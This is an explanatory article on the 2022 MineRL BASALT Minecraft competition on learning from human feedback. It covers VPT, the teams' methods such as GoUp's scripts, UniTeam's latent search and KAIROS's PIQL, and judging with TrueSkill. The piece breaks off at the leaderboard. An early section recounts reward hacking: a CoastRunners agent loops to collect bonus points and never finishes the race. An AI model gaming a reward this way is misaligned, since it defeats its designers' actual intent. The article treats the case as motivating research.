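# The NeurIPS 2022 MineRL BASALT competition on learning from human feedback in Minecraft

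## Why hold a contest without a reward function, and what did the 2022 edition ask for?

In the MineRL BASALT competition, teams build AI agents to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft, and people judge the agents' performance by watching videos. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and MineRL is the research project behind the Minecraft software that the contest uses. The first two editions took place in 2021 and 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. In 2022 the organisers asked for agents that could find a cave, build a scenic waterfall, pen farm animals and build a village house, and they deliberately supplied no formula for scoring these tasks.

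### Reward functions and how they fail

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward function, which is code that scores how well the agent is doing. Training shifts the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total score. This works if the score measures what the designer wants. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first contest, recalled a well-known case in which the score did not. An agent learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners discovered that it could loop forever collecting power-ups worth bonus points, which raised its score significantly even though it never finished the race.

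Shah and colleagues attributed the trouble to agents treating the reward function as "the single source of truth" about the best behaviour in every possible situation, including situations its author never considered. They would rather treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, which may be wrong or incomplete, and add other kinds of evidence to it. They call this family of methods learning from human feedback. "Feedback" here covers any information about the designer's intent, including demonstrations (recordings of a person doing the task), comparisons between two attempts, and corrections.

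One of the proposal's three reasons for wanting better methods of this kind is to get fuzzy tasks done. People can describe and judge these tasks but cannot easily write a reward function for them. Reinforcement learning had its famous successes in Go, Dota and StarCraft, which have a well-defined measure of winning. There is no such measure for a good summary of an article, but by 2020 researchers had trained strong summarisers by imitating human summaries and then learning from people's comparisons. Shah and colleagues also imagined a user, Alice, who tells an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would check with her first. No one can list in advance every situation that calls for checking, but an AI assistant could learn from people when they would check.

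The second reason is regulation. Legislators cannot usefully require AI to be "fair" or "safe" while no one can define those words precisely enough for developers to implement them. If the training methods existed, legislators could instead require companies to train systems to match what a reasonable person would call fair. The proposal's example is a recommender system trained to promote what people predict would improve a user's well-being. Shah and colleagues conceded in a footnote that such training only matches some particular person's predictions, and that it leaves open what to do when reasonable people disagree.

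The third is value alignment, the project of building agents that learn and pursue human objectives. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe, and learning the objective from people is a natural response. A Minecraft contest can directly test only the first of the three. The other two depend on the methods also working in far more consequential systems. People could also misuse the methods. Shah and colleagues gave the example of someone tuning a language model to produce hate speech, but they expected the benefits to be much larger than the harms.

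### Why Minecraft

Researchers usually tested such methods by taking a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, hiding its reward function from the agent, training on human feedback instead, and then checking how much of the hidden reward the agent earned. Shah and colleagues objected that the design of many of these environments reveals the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to make the winning moves gets stuck or dies, so almost any behavior that keeps the game going looks like skill. Burda and colleagues had found in 2018 that agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, tended to score highly on Atari. In Hopper, where a simulated robot has to move forward, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on a constant reward, which carries no information about the task. The agent still earned 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright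 earns points.

The goal of staying alive determines very little of what a player does in Minecraft. Players build, farm, explore and fight, and an agent placed in a new world cannot tell from the world alone that its task is to make a waterfall. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser in 2021, gave further reasons in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Researchers who test on Atari can tune their settings against the true reward, he wrote, which makes a method look better than it would be in a real application where no true reward exists. He also noted that YouTube holds an enormous amount of Minecraft video, so someone could try a "GPT-3 for Minecraft".

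In outline, that idea is to collect YouTube videos with their automatic captions and train a model to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the captions. The next step is to train an agent to take actions that produce the predicted frames, so that it imitates what people do under a given caption. The last step is to write a caption for each BASALT task that prompts the agent to do it.

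A reader of the newsletter objected to the claim that fuzzy tasks rule out automatic scoring. The reader suggested that a program could check parts of the waterfall task, such as whether the agent had found water, even if a person had to judge the beauty of the result. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but replied that any automatic score can serve as a reward function, and the point was to have tasks without one. The organisers had considered scoring from the game's internal data, which competitors could not use, but had not come up with tasks they liked as much. The reply is a sound defence of the design, but if parts of a task are easy to check, a team can write code for those parts, and a good result then depends less on learning from people. The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks towards the final score would push teams towards general methods instead.

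### The first edition

Much of the 2021 contest came out of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) listed seven members who helped with the launch, including Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. The four tasks were already in place. The organisers had also used behavioural cloning to train a baseline, a simple agent that competitors could copy and improve.

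Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to learn from demonstrations. A model learns to predict the action a human demonstrator took in each situation, then plays by acting on its own predictions. The method showed a weakness in the waterfall task, where the 2021 baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but seldom made one. Shah and colleagues suspected that this was because demonstrators spent most of their time walking around mountains and only a tiny fraction of it pouring the water. The agent also had no memory, so it could hardly know whether a waterfall in front of it was natural or one it had made, as AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, explained on the 2021 contest page.

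Competitors who wanted to learn from comparisons had a practical problem, since each experiment needed people to do the comparing. The proposal offered a workaround: develop the method on an older MineRL task that does have a reward function, such as chopping trees, and simulate the human judge. For two recordings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with total rewards $R(\tau_1)$ and $R(\tau_2)$, the simulated judge prefers the first with probability

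$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliable the judge is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the judge almost always picks the better attempt.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that the top three teams clearly beat the baseline but fell far short of people even at finding caves, which the organizers had meant to be the easy task. On the house-building task, all entries scored about the same. Only around five teams did something other than modify the baseline code. Shah and colleagues blamed, among other things, a clumsy submission system and the difficulty of telling whether a change had helped without a score. They recommended better tutorials and more baselines for the next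 contest.

### VPT, and the turn to fine-tuning

In 2022 OpenAI released a much stronger starting point. Behavioural cloning needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, but online videos show only the screen. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to fill in the missing keypresses and mouse movements.

1. Contractors played Minecraft while software recorded both the screen and their actions. The best version of the next step used 1,962 hours of this.
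2. The team trained an "inverse dynamics model" on the recordings, which infers from video what the player pressed at each moment. It may look at later frames as well as earlier ones, so it can see the effect of an action before guessing the action. On recordings held back from training it got 90.6% of keypresses right.
3. A web search turned up about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. After filtering out segments with face cameras, channel logos or the wrong game mode, the team had about 70,000 hours, and the inverse dynamics model labelled them with actions.
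4. A second model learned by behavioural cloning on the labelled video.
5. The team then fine-tuned this general model, that is, trained it further for particular purposes.

In symbols, step 4 looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The playing model $\pi_\theta$ must predict each action from the frames up to that moment, because those are all it will have when it plays. The labelling model $p_{\text{IDM}}$ can use the whole clip, which makes labelling much easier to learn. Baker and colleagues found that labelling needed about a hundredth of the data that cloning did, and that contractor play beyond about 100 hours did little to improve the cloned agent.

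Straight after step 4, the 2022 model could cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and use the planks to make a crafting table, the workbench needed to make most of the game's other tools. It could also swim, hunt and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It did these things unreliably, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors. Fine-tuning by behavioural cloning on recordings of people building basic houses raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold, and the model began to make stone tools. OpenAI reported that it sometimes attempted "rudimentary shelter construction".

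The best-known result came from fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal collected diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%. Agents that started reinforcement learning from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably.

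That last result depended on a reward function, which the BASALT tasks lack. The general model also took no instructions and continued with whatever a human player would plausibly do next. Baker and colleagues tried feeding it video captions, which is close to Shah's sketch from the year before, except that VPT predicts actions and the model in the sketch predicted frames. The captions made it weakly steerable, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the researchers considered this degree of control too low to be useful. A commenter on Shah's newsletter wrote that OpenAI "just did this exact thing", and thought it more likely that different people had come up with the idea independently than that one had borrowed it from the other.

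So by the summer of 2022 there was a free model with many of the skills that the four tasks call for, but no good way to direct it to do any of them. The organisers redesigned the contest to address this problem. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, the official NeurIPS abstract, presents the problem as harnessing what pretrained models can already do. The new baseline was a VPT model fine-tuned by behavioural cloning on demonstrations of the four tasks. The organisers and OpenAI released more than 600 hours of these demonstrations. Competitors could still ignore all this and use any method.

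### The 2022 contest

NeurIPS listed nine organisers: Anssi Kanervisto (Microsoft Research), Rohin Shah (DeepMind), Brandon Houghton (OpenAI), Byron Galbraith (Seva Inc.), Sharada Mohanty (AIcrowd), Stephanie Milani (Carnegie Mellon University), Sander Schulhoff (University of Maryland), Steven Wang (ETH Zürich) and Karolis Ramanauskas (independent). The advisers were Fei Fang, Kianté Brantley, Andrew Critch, Sam Devlin and Oriol Vinyals. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the organisers' retrospective (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), lists the funders as Microsoft, Encultured AI, AI Journal and the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

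Competitors received the task descriptions in plain English. Agents act 20 times per second, so three minutes allows 3,600 actions.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Where and with what it starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave and end the game inside it, without digging down from the surface | Plains | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good viewpoint and "take a scenic picture" by ending the game | Mountains; a water bucket, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes |
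| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house, holding at least two animals of one kind and no other kind, without harming the village | In or near a village; fences, gates, and food that attracts animals | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then turn slowly to show it off | In or near a village of any type; assorted building materials | 12 minutes |

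The tasks vary a good deal in how fuzzy they are. Whether an agent is in a cave is close to a yes-or-no question, hard mainly because a program would have to answer it from the picture. For the house, the organisers told competitors that they did not want an exact copy of a neighbouring building and preferred slight deviations in the same style. A person can follow that instruction easily, but nobody knows how to write it as code.

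The competition also had an introductory track, which did have a reward function. The task was to make a diamond shovel from a fresh start, with rewards for each new stage of crafting and 2,048 points for the shovel. An entry's score was its best result over 20 games. The track was meant to teach newcomers the software, and they could start from a VPT model that already found diamonds in about a fifth of its games.

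In the main track, an agent could use only what the contest's interface supplied, which in practice was the image on the screen. The organizers forbade extracting anything else from the game's internals, during training as well as play, reasoning that no such data is available in the real world. The controls had also changed since 2021. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a new simulator with human-like controls, in which an agent has to open the inventory and move items with the mouse to craft something.

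Beyond that, the organisers allowed nearly everything. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* explicitly permitted hand-written rules for moving the player and computer vision to detect objects. Teams could upload up to 30 MB of their own data and models. This limit excluded the VPT models and the contest's demonstrations but included other public pretrained models, which were allowed as long as they had been available by 1 July 2022 and had never been trained on Minecraft.

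Teams submitted their training code along with their agents, and the organisers retrained the finalists' agents to check that the code produced them. Because of this retraining, training for all four tasks together was limited to four days on a machine with 12 processor cores, 56 GB of memory and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. OpenAI had trained the largest VPT model for about nine days on 720 newer cards, so no competitor could repeat the pretraining. Training could also use up to ten hours of human feedback in total. Contractors gave this feedback over a remote connection after reading at most ten pages of instructions. The organisers warned that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well that way, which made live demonstrations less attractive than comparisons or simple labels.

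Human judges compared videos of the agents to produce the final ranking, and the top three teams received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000. Prizes based only on the ranking would reward any approach that worked, including hand-written rules, so the organisers set aside another $5,000 for research contributions. Each of the five advisers chose one team to receive $1,000, and teams did not need a high score to qualify. A further $1,000 went to people who helped other participants.

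The contest drew 63 teams, 446 individuals and 504 submissions, up from 37, 358 and 271 in 2021. Milani and colleagues credited part of the rise in submissions to the introductory track. They counted eleven teams as scoring above the baselines, against ten the year before, and concluded that the growth had come mostly from less experienced teams. But only eight of the eleven had final averages above the behavioural cloning baseline. Messages on the MineRL Discord server fell from 7,047 in 2021 to 5,800, though in 2021 BASALT had shared the server with MineRL Diamond, a sister contest with ordinary reward functions.

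## How did the winning and prize-winning agents work?

GoUp, UniTeam and voggite won the three main prizes, in that order, and the advisers gave their research prizes to UniTeam, KABasalt and KAIROS. All five teams built on VPT but used it differently. GoUp fine-tuned it to walk around and wrote scripts for most of the agent's other behavior. UniTeam and voggite used it to describe what was happening on the screen. Only KABasalt and KAIROS set out to train agents on people's comparisons of videos.

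### GoUp: learned eyes and legs, scripted hands

GoUp, a team from the NetEase Fuxi AI Lab, noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, looks for something such as a cave or a building site, and then does a job there. The team used machine learning for the walking and looking, because no one can write precise rules for what a cave looks like, and wrote code for the parts that people can describe exactly.

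The animal-pen agent, as Milani and colleagues describe it, has four main components:

- **A VPT model** moves the agent. GoUp fine-tuned it by imitation on the FindCave demonstrations, in which people mostly explore.
- **YOLOv5**, an object detector, finds the animals in the picture and identifies their kind.
- **MobileNet**, a small image-recognition network, picks out flat ground where the fence can go.
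- **A finite state machine** puts the steps in order. This is a hand-written list of stages, with rules for when to move from one stage to another.

A script then checks MobileNet's answer. The agent takes a few actions, and the script compares the images from before and after to tell whether the ground is flat. The agent can also dig or place blocks to level the site. If that fails, it walks on and tries somewhere else.

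GoUp labelled images from the demonstration videos by hand to train its recognition networks. It used 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. Half of the flat-ground images showed ground that was not flat, and only 250 of the mountain-top images showed a mountain top.

The house-building agent relies even more on scripts. GoUp wrote fixed sequences of actions for making pillars, walls and doors. The program detects from the screen which stage the building has reached and runs the matching sequence. It also uses Hough transforms, a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image, to aim the agent precisely. The design of the house therefore came from GoUp's programmers. For the learned parts, people demonstrated exploring and labeled objects and terrain, and this data contains no information about what makes one house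 better than another.

### UniTeam: searching for a moment to copy

UniTeam, with members from the University of Eastern Finland, Bielefeld University and the Indian Institute of Technology, did no further training. Its agent searches the demonstrations for a moment that resembles its own situation and copies what the person did next.

The method depends on VPT's internal description of a situation. VPT processes the current frame together with a memory of the previous 128 and produces a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Normally, the last part of the network turns this list into a prediction of the next key presses and mouse movement. UniTeam used the embedding and ignored the prediction. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, set out the procedure:

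1. Before the game, run demonstrations through VPT. Store the embedding of each moment with the action the person took.
2. At the start of the game, keep the agent still for one second so that VPT has some frames in its memory.
3. Compute the embedding of the current situation and find the nearest stored one.
4. Copy the action recorded there. At each later step, move one frame forward in the same demonstration, copy the next action and measure the distance again.
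5. Search again if the distance rises above 0.35, or once the agent has followed the same demonstration for 128 steps, which takes 6.4 seconds.

"Nearest" here means the smallest L1 distance, the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers, ignoring their signs:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The following example is invented and uses three numbers per embedding instead of 1,024. The agent is looking for a cave and has two demonstrations, A and B.

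| Moment | Agent's embedding | Demonstration's embedding | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) | A: (0.45, 0.25, 0.75) | 0.15 | A is nearest, so the agent copies A and walks forward |
| First search | (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) | B: (0.70, 0.10, 0.60) | 0.50 | The agent ignores B |
| One step later | (0.52, 0.22, 0.78) | A: (0.46, 0.27, 0.70) | 0.19 | Still below 0.35, so the agent keeps copying A |
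| The agent walks into a tree | (0.55, 0.40, 0.60) | A: (0.45, 0.30, 0.78) | 0.38 | Above 0.35, so the agent searches again |

The person in demonstration A had no tree in the way, so the two views start to differ as soon as the agent gets stuck. When the agent cannot carry out the copied actions, the distance between the views grows faster and a new search starts sooner. Malato and colleagues regarded this as a major advantage of the method.

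In the real agent, the average distance fell from 0.37 just before a search of this kind to between 0.16 and 0.18 just after. For searches triggered by the 128-step limit, it fell from about 0.22 to about 0.15. The demonstrations therefore usually contained a closer match, but these distances do not measure whether copying that match completed the task.

The team later tested that in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), which compared the search agent with GAIL and with VPT models of three sizes, fine-tuned by behavioural cloning. GAIL trains an agent until a second network can no longer distinguish its play from a demonstrator's. All the agents learned to find caves from the same 100 of the 5,466 available demonstrations. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues,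 2024) repeated the comparison and reported how long each agent took to set up.

| Agent | Caves found, 2023 paper | Caves found, 2024 paper | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 40% | 43.3% | 32 minutes |
| Fine-tuned VPT, small | 15% | 28.3% | 108 minutes |
| Fine-tuned VPT, medium | 25% | 33.4% | 135 minutes |
| Fine-tuned VPT, large | 30% | 23.5% | 212 minutes |
| GAIL | 0% | 0% | 347 minutes |

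The search agent came first both times and was by far the quickest to set up, but the results for the fine-tuned models are noisy. The large model was the best of the three in 2023 and the worst in 2024, when its success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points over three runs. The 2023 paper also cautions that having so few demonstrations clearly hurt the fine-tuned models, which often began by chopping down trees, a habit from their earlier training. It predicts that fine-tuning on the full dataset would help but take much longer.

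The test was also easier than the contest in that the agents did not have to recognise when they had finished. Malato and colleagues switched off the action that ends the game and counted five seconds in a cave as success, using an image classifier to help find those moments. They argued that the ending action appears at most once per demonstration, so a fine-tuned model would probably fail to learn it and the comparison would be unfair.

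The 2023 paper included some other Minecraft tasks, and the team recorded 100 new demonstrations for each. Only the search agent ever killed a zombie or a spider. In collecting logs and wheat seeds, it either matched the fine-tuned models or fell about five percentage points short. In the cave task, it sometimes reached a cave, turned away, and then found another demonstration that led it back to the same cave. Malato and colleagues suspected that enemies inside the caves were affecting which demonstrations it matched.

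The method has two settings, the distance limit and the maximum number of steps. The 2024 paper replaced the fixed limit of 0.35 with one that depends on how far the distance has grown since the last search. Trying nine values of each setting revealed no clear pattern, and a rerun with quite different values again found caves 43.3% of the time. At least in this task, the result did not depend on careful tuning. One UniTeam member, Andrew Melnik, helped apply the idea to robotics. The method in *Language-Conditioned Semantic Search-Based Policy for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Sheikh, Nandi and colleagues, 2023) copied actions from the most similar recorded robot movements and beat the baselines on CALVIN, a benchmark for robots that follow instructions.

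### voggite: making rare actions count

The third-placed team, voggite, from the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, set out to improve the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline. Running every demonstration through VPT is slow, and ordinary fine-tuning repeats this step on each pass through the data. The team instead ran VPT over the demonstrations once, saved the embeddings, and trained a small network to choose actions based on them, which let the team test new ideas quickly.

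One of these ideas dealt with the likely reason why the 2021 baseline seldom made a waterfall. Pouring takes up so few steps that a network can predict almost all of a demonstration correctly without ever doing it. The team gave each action a weight that depended on how often it occurred, so that mistakes on rare actions cost more. In general form, this adds a weight $w$ to the behavioural cloning loss:

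$$-\sum_t w(a_t) \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the saved embedding and $w$ is larger for rarer actions.

The team also noticed that some actions mark the start of a new stage in a task. After pouring the water, for example, a player has to climb down the mountain and find a good view. The team programmed these trigger actions by hand, along with their effects on later behaviour, such as making the agent less likely to walk forward once it starts building. This means the small network doesn't have to learn the stages, but someone has to identify them for every new task. The team hoped to replace the hand-written triggers with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns both the stages and when to switch between them.

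### The research prizes and KABasalt

Before voting on the research prizes, the advisers read descriptions of the teams' methods and watched videos of the agents. They voted independently, giving UniTeam and KABasalt two votes each and KAIROS one. According to Milani and colleagues, the advisers generally preferred elegant, intuitive and ambitious approaches, even if the agents scored poorly. UniTeam's two votes added $2,000 to its second-place prize (Bielefeld University, *Bielefeld neuroinformatics researchers take second place in Minecraft-based AI agent competition*, 2023).

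KABasalt, a team from Karlsruhe, wanted to train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good people would find a behaviour. Because a reward model can score far more attempts than people have time to watch, it makes reinforcement learning possible on a task with no reward function. KABasalt planned to begin with imitation and preferences involving the demonstrations, then improve the agent using people's preferences between attempts.

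KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT work with two existing code libraries: *Imitation*, which contains methods for learning from people, and Stable-Baselines3, which contains reinforcement learning algorithms. Their interfaces were incompatible with VPT, so the team had to package the VPT network in one form as an agent and in another as a reward model. Milani and colleagues called this integration the team's main contribution. After the contest, the team was still adding features, including support for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from play recorded earlier in training. KABasalt therefore won its prize more for laying the groundwork for preference learning on VPT than for showing that it produces better agents.

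### KAIROS: from a hand-built winner to learning from comparisons

KAIROS, a team based mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, had won the 2021 contest with a design much like GoUp's. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) explained in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* that the 40 to 80 demonstrations per task available that year were too few for behavioural cloning to work well. The team instead labelled 81,888 images and trained a network to recognise 12 situations, such as facing a wall, standing at the top of a mountain or having a pen with animals in view. A hand-written state machine used this network's output to switch between subtasks. A second network, trained on the demonstrations, controlled walking, and fixed sequences of actions handled nearly everything else.

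The 2021 agent also kept a map. Under the rules, the agent could not see its position, so the program estimated it by adding up the agent's steps and turns. A Minecraft player walks at 4.317 metres per second and each frame lasts 0.05 seconds, so one frame of walking should cover about 0.216 metres. The program could then lead the agent back to animals it had seen earlier. The estimate drifted whenever the agent got stuck, because the program kept counting steps the agent had not taken.

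To find out which parts mattered, the team asked seven people to make 268 comparisons among the full agent, a version that explored at random instead of using the learned walking, a behavioural cloning agent, and human players. For task performance, the full agent was rated 25.5, the random explorer 24.2, behavioural cloning 20.3 and human players 32.6, with uncertainties of 1.4 to 1.9. The random explorer achieved most of the full agent's improvement over behavioural cloning, and the difference between the full agent and the random explorer is too small to separate from chance. On house-building, the random explorer was rated higher than the full agent.

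In 2022 KAIROS abandoned this design for a new algorithm, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), which learns from demonstrations and comparisons together. While the agent is training, it produces videos of its attempts, and people say which of two videos shows the task done better. The team added an output to the VPT network that predicts a reward for each step. It trained this output with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023), in *DIP-RL*, wrote it out when they presented PIQL's successor:

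$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(\tau_i) - \hat{R}(\tau_j))}}, \qquad \hat{R}(\tau) = \sum_{(o, a) \in \tau} \hat{r}(o, a)$$

Here $\hat{r}(o, a)$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a$ on seeing frame $o$, and $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the total for attempt $\tau$. The formula is the one the 2021 proposal used for its simulated judge, with $\beta = 1$. The proposal used it to generate choices from known rewards, but a reward model uses it to estimate rewards from known choices.

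Training adjusts the predicted rewards to minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over all the choices people made. If the model gives one attempt a total reward of 5 and another a total of 3, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person does prefer the first and 2.13 if they prefer the second. In the latter case, training raises the second attempt's total relative to the first's.

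The agent must then use these rewards to choose actions. PIQL trains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Four terms in the training loss shape the agent:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Makes the Q-function favour what the demonstrators did. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that, unlike behavioural cloning, takes account of what each action leads to. |
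| Reinforcement learning | Makes the agent seek the reward learned from comparisons. It pulls each Q-value towards the predicted reward for the current step plus the estimated value of the next situation. |
| Behavioural cloning | Penalises the agent for giving a low probability to the actions demonstrators took. |
| KL divergence | Penalises large changes in the agent's action probabilities between one round of training and the next. |

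Demonstrations and comparisons make up for each other's weaknesses. Novoseller and colleagues pointed out that a comparison conveys only one bit of information. Early in training, people also often have to choose between two bad attempts. If each comparison took 30 seconds, the contest's ten-hour limit would allow only 1,200 of them. Demonstrations show good behaviour from the start, but they do not show which of the agent's own mistakes matter most.

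In the contest, PIQL scored slightly below the behavioural cloning baseline. Part of the difficulty was that the VPT controls allow 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements, or more than a million joint actions. Novoseller and colleagues found this too many to learn from their data.

NotYourRL, which came third in the 2021 competition, trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. To save time, the team had labelled the comparisons automatically, always ranking human play above the agent's and the agent's above random actions. Shah and colleagues suggested that these clips might be easy to tell apart without conveying much about the task.

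PIQL's successor, DIP-RL, also automatically ranks human play above the agent's. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on chopping down trees, with 25 demonstrations, one fixed world and a maximum of four logs per game. They cut the controls to 24 button combinations and nine camera movements. In its best games, the agent collected all four logs, as the human players did. On average, it collected about two and a half times as many logs as an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the task's true reward. But SQIL, a simpler method that gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own steps 0, collected about 14% more logs per game than DIP-RL.

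## How were the agents judged, and what did the scores show?

The judges watched two videos of the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system turned about 3,000 of these choices into scores. GoUp won clearly, but no agent matched the two human players on any of the four tasks.

### One judgement from start to finish

After submissions closed, the organisers ran each agent in ten Minecraft worlds per task. Minecraft generates a world from a number called a seed, so the organisers fixed the seeds to give every agent the same starting places and surroundings. As upper and lower bounds, they also recorded two people doing the tasks in the same worlds, and an agent that chose its actions at random.

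The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, the paper that released the judgements as a dataset, described what happened when a worker took the job:

1. The site picked one of the four tasks at random.
2. It picked two agents whose comparison should do the most to reduce the uncertainty in the ratings, and showed a video of each in the same world.
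3. The worker read the task description and could look at example videos, with explanations of what made them good.
4. The worker chose left, right or draw for the better performance overall, and wrote a reason.
5. The worker also answered more specific questions, such as whether each player had found a cave.

The reasons workers gave averaged 37 words. One worker who compared two animal pens chose the left player for doing everything the task required, and complained that the other "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it. Workers took about five minutes, so they earned roughly $44 an hour. The whole evaluation cost $14,849.

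Workers could see the job only if they had completed at least 10,000 jobs on the site and had an approval rate of 99%. They then had to mark at least 65% of the checkboxes correctly in an eight-question quiz on Minecraft. The organisers read the written reasons and removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, but the most active gave only a tenth of the total. In their retrospective, Milani and colleagues said that the written reasons had helped substantially in finding bad answers, and recommended them to other contests with human judges.

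A public leaderboard gave competitors some idea of their standing before the final judging. In 2021 it relied on comparisons by visitors and fellow competitors, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. In 2022 an organiser instead watched one recording for each task and graded it from 1 (random) to 5 (human level). According to AIcrowd, these grades did not affect the final ranking. The final judging ran from November 2022 to January 2023, so the results the organisers presented at NeurIPS in December were preliminary.

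### From choices to scores

The organisers calculated the ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players of similar ability in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006), in *TrueSkill*, represent a player's skill with two numbers: $\mu$, the best estimate, and $\sigma$, the uncertainty of that estimate. They assume that a player's performance varies from game to game around their true skill, and that the better performance wins unless the two are close enough for a draw.

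For a game between A and B that A wins, A's estimate rises by

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c} \cdot \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B - \varepsilon}{c}$$

Here $\beta$ is how much performance varies between games, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin within which a game counts as a draw. $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $t$. The fraction $\phi/\Phi$ is larger when A's win is more surprising.

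In the documentation of the *TrueSkill* software package, Lee (2018) works through a first game between two new players. Both start at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$. With the package's default settings, $\sigma_A^2/c$ is 5.27 and $\phi/\Phi$ is 0.83, so the winner, A, gains 4.40 points.

| | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 25.0 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 8.3 |
| If A wins | 29.4 ± 7.2 | 20.6 ± 7.2 |
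| If they draw | 25.0 ± 6.5 | 25.0 ± 6.5 |

Suppose A wins and they play again. If A wins a second time, as expected, each rating moves by only about 1.8 points, but if B wins, each moves by about 6.0. A draw between two new players doesn't change either estimate, but it makes both more certain, because it is evidence that the players are about equally good.

Herbrich and colleagues also pointed out that games are most informative when their results are hardest to predict, so it makes sense to use the ratings to choose the pairs. Lee's documentation suggests that a player needs about 12 two-player games for a reasonable estimate. The BASALT data covers 17 agents, including the two people, and each appeared in an average of 80 to 108 comparisons per task.

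Each agent received a separate rating for each task. To combine them, the organisers first put the tasks on a common scale:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $x$ is one agent's estimated skill at the task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for all the agents. A score of 1 usually means an agent was one standard deviation better than average. Scaling the scores this way stops a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the result.

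The minimum of 1 in the denominator is for tasks on which everyone performs about the same. On such tasks $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it would magnify small differences that may be due to chance. In 2021, the normalised house-building scores ran only from −0.12 to 0.18, while Shah and colleagues put the typical uncertainty of a single rating at 0.7. Without the minimum, the best house-building score would have been about 2. Rescaling the published 2021 scores by their actual spread on each task also changes the overall winner, moving obsidian from second place to first and KAIROS from first to fourth.

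### The 2022 leaderboard

| | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
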